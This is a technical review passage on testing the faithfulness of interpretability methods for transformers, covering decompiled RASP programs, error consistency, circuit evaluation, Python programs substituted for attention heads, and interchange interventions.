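Another program uses averages instead of counts to track brackets nested at most four deep. It computes the shares of tokens that are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share.

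### What the test covers

To pass, a program must match the network's top prediction at every scored position on at least 90% of random strings up to length 150. This is much harder in a copying task, which can have 75 scored positions, than in the task of finding the most frequent letter, which has just one.

The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, so about two thirds of the test strings are longer than any in their training data. But the researchers also used strings of up to 150 symbols to choose the gates and constants, so the test includes no kind of string that the program wasn't fitted to.

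For formal languages, the network reads a string and outputs the set of symbols allowed next at each position. The program must output exactly the same sets. All the test strings belong to the language, so the test couldn't expose a mistake like that of the LSTM that accepted `25.net` as an email address.

### Which networks could be decompiled

The study partly tested a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues count a network as length-generalizing if it is right on at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols. They achieved this on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks and decompiled a network for each. The table gives the scores of the finished programs, with two scores for tasks where they print programs for two networks.

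| Task | Match after pruning | Match of the finished program | Finished program's accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 98%, 98% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| More common bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 92%, 97% | 80%, 97% | 77%, 97% |
| Sorting | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Counting from one number to another | 90%, 94% | 92%, 86% | 92%, 86% |
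| Copying, no symbol repeated | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| The same, in reverse order | 96%, 97% | 95%, 98% | 97%, 99% |
| Copying, no adjacent pair repeated | 94%, 99% | 91%, 99% | 92%, 99% |

Two programs passed the 90% threshold after pruning but fell below it when primitives were used to make them easier to read. In both cases, the other program for the same task stayed above 90%.

The two programs in the last row come from one network at different points in its training. The earlier program compares two symbols separately and adds the scores. The later one first combines three symbols into a single variable. The network could already copy long strings almost perfectly at the earlier point, so its behaviour hardly changed even though its method did.

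Of 17 formal languages, 14 had a length-generalizing network, and Huang and colleagues decompiled nine of those networks. The programs matched their networks on 98% to 100% of strings. Some of these languages are very simple. For example, the program for strings made only of ones is a single constant, because the same symbols are allowed next at every position. The researchers couldn't decompile the other five networks because they couldn't replace the layer normalization with a fixed scale. Those networks still scored 100% at every length tested, so a failed decompilation doesn't show that a network generalizes badly.

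One of the five learned a language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. According to theory, a RASP dialect linked to length generalization can't express this language. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network may have scored so well only because they didn't build a hard test set for it.

In the main results, the researchers could not decompile any network that failed to length-generalize. A further experiment with ten random seeds per task produced exceptions. They decompiled two of the ten networks trained on the interleaved strings, although none generalized, and nine of the ten trained on reversed copying, although only eight generalized. Generalization and decompilability are correlated, but neither guarantees the other.

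### Does the program make the network's mistakes?

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. This threshold is too low to show that a program reproduces an accurate network's mistakes. If the network and the program are each right on 95% of inputs, both are right on at least 90%, so they agree on at least 90% even if they never make a mistake on the same input.

If the mistakes are independent and the task has only two possible answers, the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, uses the same calculation to show that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

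A program that is always right agrees with the network exactly when the network is right, so its match accuracy equals the network's accuracy. Every length-generalizing network in the main results was right on over 90% of strings in each range of lengths. So a programmer could have written a correct solution for any of these tasks without seeing the weights, and it would have passed.

A better measure for this purpose is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used to compare image classifiers with people. It asks whether two systems are right and wrong on the same inputs more often than chance would predict:

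κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if mistakes were independent. For the two systems that are each 95% accurate, κ is 1 if they fail on the same inputs and about −0.05 if they share no failures. If the program is always right and the network makes any mistakes, κ is 0, even if match accuracy is 99%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ is undefined when both systems are perfect, and that a difference in accuracy limits its possible values.

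Huang and colleagues don't report error consistency, but their accuracy figures give some indication of it. The one-layer network for the most frequent letter was right on 100% of strings up to length 50, 99.7% of those from 51 to 100, and 98.4% of those from 101 to 150, an average of about 99.4%. The program scored 100% on the task and matched the network on 99% of strings, as one would expect if it reproduced none of the network's mistakes. The same is true of the program for brackets nested up to twelve deep. Primitives raised that program's accuracy from 92% to 100%, and it ended up more accurate than the network.

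For sorting, by contrast, the network was right on about 99% of lists and the finished program on only 90%, so most of their disagreements are on lists that only the program got wrong.

If a program matches the network more often than it is right, the two must sometimes give the same wrong answer. Of the 22 programs in the paper, only the less accurate one for interleaved strings meets this condition. It was right on 77% of inputs and matched the network on 80%, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least about 3% of inputs, provided that both scores come from the same sample.

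That condition may not always hold. The finished program for copying without repeats is listed as 100% accurate, and its network was right on over 99% of strings, so the two should agree on at least 98%, but the reported match is 94%.

A direct check would measure how often the program matches the network, using only inputs that the network gets wrong. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, 10,000 strings of 101 to 150 symbols would include about 160 such inputs.

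Besides the match score, there is other evidence that these programs describe the networks. Each program was derived from the network's own weights through pruning, unlike a solution written by a programmer. For the most frequent letter, ten networks with different random seeds all led to the same program. This is good evidence that the networks average over the string and pick the largest share, but weaker evidence about details that pruning removed. Match accuracy also doesn't test the intermediate variables, which are tested with interchange interventions instead.

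### Programs fitted on training lengths only

Networks that fail on long strings make many mistakes, and a short program that reproduced those mistakes would be valuable. Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile one such network, the parity network, which was right on 93.9% of strings up to length 50 but only 63.2% of those from length 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%.

Such failures may occur because the test is too demanding. A network might follow a simple method on familiar lengths but behave erratically on longer strings, and no short program could match it on both. To check this, the researchers took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, one was right 50.8% of the time and the other five were never right. The researchers then fitted and tested programs only on strings of up to 50 symbols.

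This made three of the six decompilable. For the other three, replacing layer normalization with a fixed scale still left match accuracy near zero, even on lengths where the network was almost always right. Evidently, a network can be highly accurate on the training distribution without using a method that this technique can turn into a short program.

The three successful programs describe their networks only on strings up to length 50. On longer strings, layer normalization begins to affect the networks' answers in a way that a fixed scale can't reproduce, and the programs' outputs no longer match the networks' outputs. The programs therefore can't explain why the networks fail on longer strings.

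## Simplified transformers that diverge on unfamiliar inputs

Three of the programs that Huang and colleagues fitted on short strings stopped matching their networks on longer ones. Milder simplifications, which leave most of the network in place, can also diverge from it on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on nested brackets and on code completion. They then replaced some of each network's internal activations with simpler versions and compared the simplified network with the full one. The simplified networks matched the full ones more closely on inputs like the training data than on inputs that required generalization.

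### Nested brackets and two ways to simplify

In a language with several types of bracket, each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. After `([{}`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`. A transformer can find the allowed closing bracket in two steps. It first computes how deeply each bracket is nested. An attention head then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which here is `[`.

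A researcher can simplify the activations by dimension reduction or clustering. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of dimension reduction, finds the few directions along which the activations are largest or vary most over a data set, and the researcher discards the rest. Clustering sorts the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. Both make a network easier to read, since a person can plot two directions or give ten clusters names like "depth 3". To test a simplification, the researcher puts the simplified activations back into the network and runs the remaining steps as usual.

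The easiest bracket tests used patterns of opening and closing that had occurred in training. For example, `([])` and `{()}` have the same pattern but use different brackets. Harder tests used new patterns, and some nested the brackets more deeply than any training string.

Clustering can make a simplified transformer fail on brackets nested more deeply than those in its training strings. Suppose the training strings have at most ten levels and each cluster corresponds to one depth. Depths 11 and 12 are then probably assigned to the cluster for depth 10, so the simplified model treats opening brackets at all three depths alike. After the bracket at depth 12 closes, the attention head should attend to the opening bracket at depth 11, but it attends to the one at depth 12 because that is more recent. The full network may still distinguish these depths.

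Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found that simplified versions of networks failed to generalize in some cases where the original network succeeded, and generalized better than the network in others. They also found gaps on code completion, so the problem isn't limited to artificial bracket strings.

### What the fitting data leaves out

A small invented network can produce both kinds of error. It predicts whether the next closing bracket is round or square. Its activation just before the output consists of two numbers, a and b, and it outputs "round" if a + b is positive. The signs of a and b vary independently, and their sizes depend on how deeply the string is nested.

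| | a | b | Number that decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow strings | 3 or −3 | 0.1 or −0.1 | a |
| Deep strings | 1 or −1 | 4 or −4 | b |

A researcher who fits a one-number simplification on shallow strings will keep a and drop b, because b contributes only 0.01 to the average squared activation of 9.01. The simplified network answers "round" whenever a is positive. It agrees with the full network on every shallow string but on only half of the deep ones.

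If b gives the correct bracket on deep strings, the full network is always right and the simplified one is right half the time, so someone studying the simplified network would underestimate the full one. If a gives the correct bracket and b is interference, the accuracies are swapped and that person would overestimate the full network.

Underestimating a network can mean missing an ability or a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of researchers who find no circuit for deception in a simplified model and conclude that the original is safe. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the original may compute its answers differently. Overestimating a network can lead someone to rely on it for inputs that it gets wrong.

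Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, work out how much of the activation a simplification loses when the inputs change. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the simplification keeps, and Π* the projection onto the best directions for the new inputs, with the same number of directions in each. The distance between them is Δ = ‖Π* − Π‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The extra squared error from keeping the wrong directions then satisfies

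(γ/2)·Δ² ≤ extra error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)·Δ²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the average squared activations along the strongest and weakest principal directions on the new inputs. The gap γ is the difference in average squared activation between the weakest direction that Π* keeps and the strongest that it drops. In the invented network, the two directions have averages of 16 and 1 on deep strings, so γ = 15. With Δ² = 2, both bounds equal 15. The extra loss is indeed 15, because dropping b loses 16 and dropping a would have lost only 1.

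The formula measures lost activation, not changed answers. If the network's last step didn't use b, the loss would be just as large but every answer would stay the same.

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair for sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The repair rotates the learned directions towards those the network uses on the new inputs. In their experiments, this preserved the causal role of the directions at least as well as retraining. But it needs a sample of the new inputs, so it can't help with a change that nobody anticipated.

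### Networks that agree until the inputs change

Trained networks show both kinds of error on a simpler bracket task. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings with one type of bracket to accept properly nested strings, like `(())`, and reject strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all these strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `))((`, which have equal counts but are not properly nested, so the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

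All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few one-layer networks accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. These networks must have used another method on familiar strings, because the first symbol alone would give the wrong answer on half of the strings they had to reject. Someone extracting a program from their behaviour on familiar strings would therefore have no reason to include the first-symbol rule.

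Li and colleagues also made every attention head weight all its available positions equally. This drastic simplification reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so the simplified networks must have given nearly the same answers as the originals. It had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the correlation between a network's change on familiar strings and its change on unfamiliar ones was only 0.24.

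The direction of the change depended on what the heads had been attending to. A position is a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Some heads always attended to violations. Equal attention made networks with these heads follow the nesting rule less often, so the simplified version underestimated how often the original followed it. Other heads attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Equal attention made networks with these heads follow the rule more often, so the simplified version overestimated this.

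Even the description of a single head could fail on unfamiliar strings. None of these strings ended on a violation, so the heads of the second type should have attended to the other positions. But a quarter of the heads that matched the description on familiar strings attended to violations instead.

Networks in which either type of attention head appeared on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The attention patterns therefore still helped to predict the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar strings, even where the effect of removing a pattern on familiar strings predicted it poorly.

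### Circuits outside the data that produced them

Researchers often explain a behaviour of a larger language model with a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they believe produces the behaviour. They test the circuit by ablation, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with an average or with activity from another input.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Their score compares how strongly the circuit and the full network prefer the right answer to a particular wrong one. A score of 1 means the average preference is equally strong in both, and 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network.

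In one task, the model gets a list of which object is in which box and then answers a question about one of the boxes. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on new questions of the same kind but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task versions across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

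The data used to find a circuit affects its scores even when the circuit's size is fixed. With 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Adding unfamiliar cases to the fitting data can therefore help, if the researcher knows which cases to add.

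Another approach is to leave out components whose membership in the circuit is unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applied this to image classifiers, then repeated the search for each circuit on altered image collections. The new circuits generally overlapped with the originals more than they did when ordinary methods were used, although results on one collection, ImageNet-O, varied widely. This stability is encouraging, but a circuit can have the same components on two data sets and still produce outputs that differ from the network's.

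Circuits can also overestimate a network's performance on its usual inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between circuit and network separately on the inputs the network gets right and those it gets wrong. One of its tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model, gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 884 of 100,000 test sentences.

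A well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which researchers had worked out by hand, agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences that GPT-2 got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Only two names were possible, so the circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8%. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. A network's errors are often close calls that any simplification could reverse, but the gap on this task remained between errors and correct answers that were equally close.

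Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted attention heads at particular word positions, 63 combinations in all. On a new set of 26,000 sentences, the share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because GPT-2 made only 225 errors, agreement over all the sentences rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%.

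### Looking for the worst disagreements

An average also gives little information about the worst inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement inputs for each of three published circuits. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the prompt and took the activity of all other components from the replacement input. They then compared the circuit's output probabilities with the full network's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

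| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name of the recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The test was stricter than the one the circuits had originally passed, because the replacement input could differ from the prompt in every detail, not just the names. The year circuit still gave the same top answer as the network, even in its ten worst cases.

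The worst cases for the recipient circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Zhang and colleagues later found more direct evidence that the object matters. When they replaced the object information in their restored heads with information about a snack, this removed 107 of the 137 errors that those heads had brought back.

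Ranking a large sample still finds only the failures in that sample. Sampling can put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence, but not on the divergence of the worst input. According to calculations by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,282 independent samples are enough to set this limit for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Setting it for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin, takes 31,236 samples.

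A solver can search for failures without sampling inputs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) applies one to the networks that Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed to be converted into Python. The solver takes the program and the task as logical constraints and looks for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues then run the program on that input to confirm the failure.

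One program had to label each symbol in a string with the number of times it occurred. It was right on every string in a random test set, but the solver found that it failed on seven 4s in a row. The program counted the 4s correctly but output six, because no training example had required the answer seven and so the program had no label for it.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 strings of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet. It failed on 42 strings, all of which contained some symbol six or seven times. A tester drawing uniformly from the full set would need about 24,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure. When they added examples with larger counts to the training data and trained five new networks, all five were right on every string.

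These searches tested the programs and networks on the task but didn't compare them with each other. The two can differ widely if the program is extracted before training has made the network's choices definite. Partway through training on addition, one network got the whole answer right 90.5% of the time, while the program extracted from it got all the answer digits right 14.2% of the time.

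## Python programs substituted for attention heads

Lee and colleagues could run one of their small networks on every possible input. A pretrained language model has too many possible inputs for that, and nobody has a short program that reproduces the whole model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead extracted programs for individual attention heads in four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT). They then ran the models with some of the heads replaced by their programs.

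### From attention matrix to Python

An attention matrix records where a head looks in a text. It has one row and one column for each token, and the entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The head computes the matrix as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The head calculates a query and a key for each token from the residual stream. Each is a list of d numbers, and Q and K hold these lists for all the tokens. Softmax turns each row of attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much of each token's value, a third list of numbers, goes into the head's output. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT it can also attend to later ones.

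Hayes and colleagues asked another language model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that takes a sentence, without the network's activations, and returns the head's attention matrix. The prompt describes the head by listing some of its attention weights on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one GPT-2 head, each word attends almost entirely to itself. In a sentence that begins "He followed me everywhere!", the weight from "everywhere" to itself is 1.000.

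The researchers ran each candidate function and compared the matrices it produced with the head's own. They showed the model that wrote the function the cases where the two matched best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. Covering all 1,664 heads in the four models took fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150.

Some heads need only a trivial program. This one makes every token attend to the first:

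```python
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

Some programs use grammar. *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li for an earlier stage of the work, gives one program that connects words linked in the sentence's grammatical tree and another that attends to upcoming punctuation.

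### Measuring the overlap

The first fidelity test is intersection over union (IoU). It compares the real matrix A with the predicted matrix Â entry by entry, adds up the smaller of each pair, and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

In a two-token text, for example, an attention head might assign 0.6 of the second token's attention to the first token and 0.4 to the second, while the program predicts 0.9 and 0.1.

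| Entry | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token to second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token to first | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second token to itself | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The IoU is 1.7/2.3, or about 74%. The program puts 0.3 of the total weight of 2 in the wrong place, so the misplaced share, m, is 15%. Because every row adds up to 1, IoU = (1 − m)/(1 + m). This formula can be used to convert the published scores from one measure to the other.

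| Model | Heads | Mean IoU with the best program | Share of attention in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | at least 18% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | at least 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | at least 12% |

The last column gives lower limits because converting a mean IoU to a share understates the mean share. An appendix to the paper lists lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), so the averages are best treated as rough. The paper gives no mean for BERT, whose heads were the hardest to fit. In all four models, the best programs clearly beat matrices that spread attention evenly or put it on random tokens.

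A head's "best program" is the one that performed best when Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the model's library on that head. For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), that program had been written for a different head. If programs were assigned at random, about one head would get its own, and six did. The prompts therefore seem to have produced a useful collection of common patterns more than a description of each head.

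A small set of programs recurs through nearly all of Llama-3B, but Hayes and colleagues note that heads in the same category can behave quite differently. For example, a head may send most tokens' attention to the first token but occasionally do something else. Reusing a program is reasonable when two heads behave alike, but if they differ, the program must be leaving out something that at least one of them does.

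### Putting the program into the model

The second test measures whether such differences affect the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues replaced a head's attention matrix with the program's and ran the rest of the model as usual. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

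Heads were replaced in order of IoU, starting with the best fits. At best, replacing a quarter of a model's heads raised perplexity by 16%, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token fell by about 14%. Higher IoU also predicted a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation above 0.9 across pairs of heads and programs in every model.

The perplexity test used the same data set of children's stories as the prompts. To test the models on less familiar text, the researchers used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science questions and everyday, physical and causal reasoning: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQa and COPA. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly lower the scores.

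Both measurements assess how well the altered model performs, not how closely it matches the original. Some models scored slightly better after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues compare to pruning, where removing parts of a network can improve its performance. But a better score is evidence against the programs' fidelity, because some of the model's answers must have changed.

General benchmarks can also miss a large loss in one skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting the five heads most important for mathematical word problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut its arithmetic score by about 60% but its general benchmark scores by only 1%. Accuracy is least informative near 0% or 100%. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Juli Huang tested GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task where it scored 0%,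 so no deletion could lower its score. The model scored 99.5% on a copying task, where a deletion could make it much less confident without changing its answers.

### Deleting the head instead

Replacing a head with a program can be harmless because the program is right or because the head hardly matters. Hayes and colleagues included baselines to help distinguish these cases. One inserts a program from the wrong category to check whether the head needs its own kind of pattern. Another, zero ablation, sets the head's output to zero.

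Substituting a simple positional baseline for just 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Deleting heads is a much stronger baseline. In some models, deleting the heads that were replaced first did about as little harm as substituting the program, so for those heads the test hardly distinguishes a good program from no program.

The likely reason is that many heads use the first token as an attention sink, which receives attention that isn't useful elsewhere. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) found that sink tokens have unusually small values, so a head that attends to one adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value to zero in every head barely changed benchmark scores.

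A hypothetical example shows how this affects the two tests. A head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, which has value 0, and 0.05 to another token, which has value 2.

| What runs | Attention weights | IoU for this row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real head | 0.95, 0.05 | 100% | 0.1 |
| First-token program | 1, 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Equal-attention program | 0.5, 0.5 | 38% | 1 |
| Nothing (head deleted) | none | none | 0 |

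The first-token program gets a high IoU but misses everything the head contributes, so its output is the same as if the head were deleted. The equal-attention program does far more damage than deletion because it adds ten times the head's normal output. Heads like this would produce a strong correlation between IoU and perplexity even if the high-scoring programs explained nothing useful. First-token programs fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads, so this could account for much of the early success, though probably not all of it.

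Other deletion experiments suggest that many different replacements for a head can be harmless. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted the quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads that attended most strongly to the start marker. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, three of which Hayes and colleagues also used, fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was much more sensitive to the deletion, rising from 7.71 to 20.55. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected heads separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could delete an average of 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output usually identified inactive heads better than its attention to the first token.

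A head that is inactive on one kind of text may be important on another. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that acts as an attention sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. Deleting it had little effect on the model's performance on the articles but substantially worsened it on the code. A first-token program fitted to that head only on prose would therefore match it well on prose but poorly on code.

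Deleting a head incorrectly can change which heads appear important. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all its heads in a final matrix multiplication, and Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the result after this mixing. The five heads this code ranked as most important included none of the five found by correct deletion. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that even correct zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation with the input, whereas replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. A program could therefore beat zero ablation just by restoring something close to the average.

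A more informative score would measure how much of the damage from deletion the program repairs:

share repaired = (loss when deleted − loss with program) / (loss when deleted − original loss)

Here loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the score is the share of the loss increase from deleting a head that the program avoids. If deleting a head raises the loss by 0.10 and replacing it with the program raises the loss by 0.02, the score is 80%. If both raise the loss by 0.001, the score is zero, even though the program barely changes perplexity. When deleting a head does almost no harm, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score means little, so such heads are poor evidence for or against a match.

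### From single heads to the whole model

Even a perfect program for every head would leave most of the model unexplained. The programs replace the query and key matrices, which hold about 14 million of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights. The network still computes the values, the feed-forward blocks and the output step. A reader of the programs would know which tokens each head attends to, but not what information the head moves or how later layers use it.

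Good scores for separate heads also don't guarantee that the heads can be replaced together. Suppose two heads both copy a name to the end of a sentence, and the next layer needs only one copy. A bad program for either head does no harm while the other head still works, so both programs pass when tested separately, but the name is lost when both heads are replaced.

Real models have related forms of backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes later components that partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components were already opposing the removed signal, and that removing it simply ends that opposition. In models where two neurons carried much of a true-or-false judgement, disturbing both could shift later components by more than the sum of the shifts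 from disturbing each alone, so tests on one part at a time would underestimate the effect.

Hayes and colleagues replaced many heads together, which is a better test than adding up individual scores. But the 16% rise in perplexity they report comes from replacing only the best-fitting quarter of heads. If each further quarter also multiplied perplexity by 1.16, replacing every head would raise it by 1.16⁴ − 1, or 81%. The real rise would probably be larger, because the remaining heads fit less well and a substantial fraction have an IoU below 60%.

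A real head's attention depends on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so changing an earlier head can change which tokens a later head attends to. A program substituted for the later head reads only the text, so its attention matrix stays the same. The program could therefore match the head perfectly on every normal run and still produce the wrong attention matrix when a researcher intervenes on an earlier layer.

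Checks on separate parts of a network can add up to a check on the whole, but only with explicit rules for how errors combine. A high average IoU doesn't provide such a rule. Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their RASP work by comparing a whole decompiled program with a whole network.

Experiments on feed-forward blocks show how quickly errors can accumulate. Transcoders are trained substitutes for these blocks that use more interpretable features. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), replacing one block of a small language model with a transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its original accuracy when substitutes replaced late blocks, but got worse when they replaced blocks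 in every layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a language model in which such substitutes replace all the feed-forward blocks. On any one prompt, researchers can make this model reproduce the original activations exactly by holding the attention patterns and normalization fixed and adding a correction for each layer's error. When the substitutes' outputs completely replace the original activations, the model's top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of prompts.

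## Binary increment and the test of intermediate steps

If a program with several steps is meant to describe how a network works, researchers can test each step inside the network without replacing any of its parts. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) did this in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* for small transformers trained to add one to a binary number. Their three-step program came from theoretical work on what transformers can compute, not from the networks' weights, but the same test works for an extracted program.

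### The program as a causal model

The network reads an n-bit number b₁…bₙ with the most significant bit first, then a separator, and outputs the next number y₁…yₙ. A number made only of ones wraps round to zero. For each output position k, the program takes three steps:

1. Retrieve the input bit: B = bₖ.
2. Compute the carry: C is 1 if every bit to the right of position k is a 1, and 0 otherwise.
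3. Output the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two: Y is 1 if exactly one of B and C is 1.

The last bit has nothing to its right, so its carry is always 1 and adding one always flips it. For the input 011, which is 3, the program computes 100, which is 4:

| Position | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues turn this program into a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from the input or from other variables, with no circular dependencies. Here B and C depend on the input, and Y depends on B and C. The model also defines what happens when someone overrides a variable. For example, overriding C replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the equations for B and Y unchanged.

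### Swapping one step

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the base with one variable set to its value on the source. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to debugging a program by pausing it on two inputs, copying a variable from the second run into the first, and letting the first continue.

For example, the base input could be 011 and the source input 010. The base has first bit B = 0 and carry C = 1, so its first output bit is 0 XOR 1 = 1. The source has a carry of 0 because its last bit is 0. Copying that carry into the base changes the first output bit to 0 XOR 0 = 0. If the network follows the program, copying the part of its activations that holds the carry from the source run into the base run should also change its first output bit from 1 to 0.

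This pair can't distinguish the carry from the finished answer, because the source's first output bit is also 0 and copying either one would change the output in the same way. The source 110 is more useful because its carry is 0 but its first output bit is 1. Copying its carry should change the base's output to 0, while copying its answer would leave the output at 1.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the program agree:

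IIA(V) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(h̃) = H(do(V := V(x_s)))(x_b) ]

V is the variable under test, and the sum runs over a set D of |D| pairs, each with a base x_b and a source x_s. N(h̃) is the network's output on the base after the swap, where h̃ denotes the altered activations. H is the causal model, and V(x_s) is the value of V on the source. The right-hand side of the comparison is the program's output on the base with V set to V(x_s). The bracket 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

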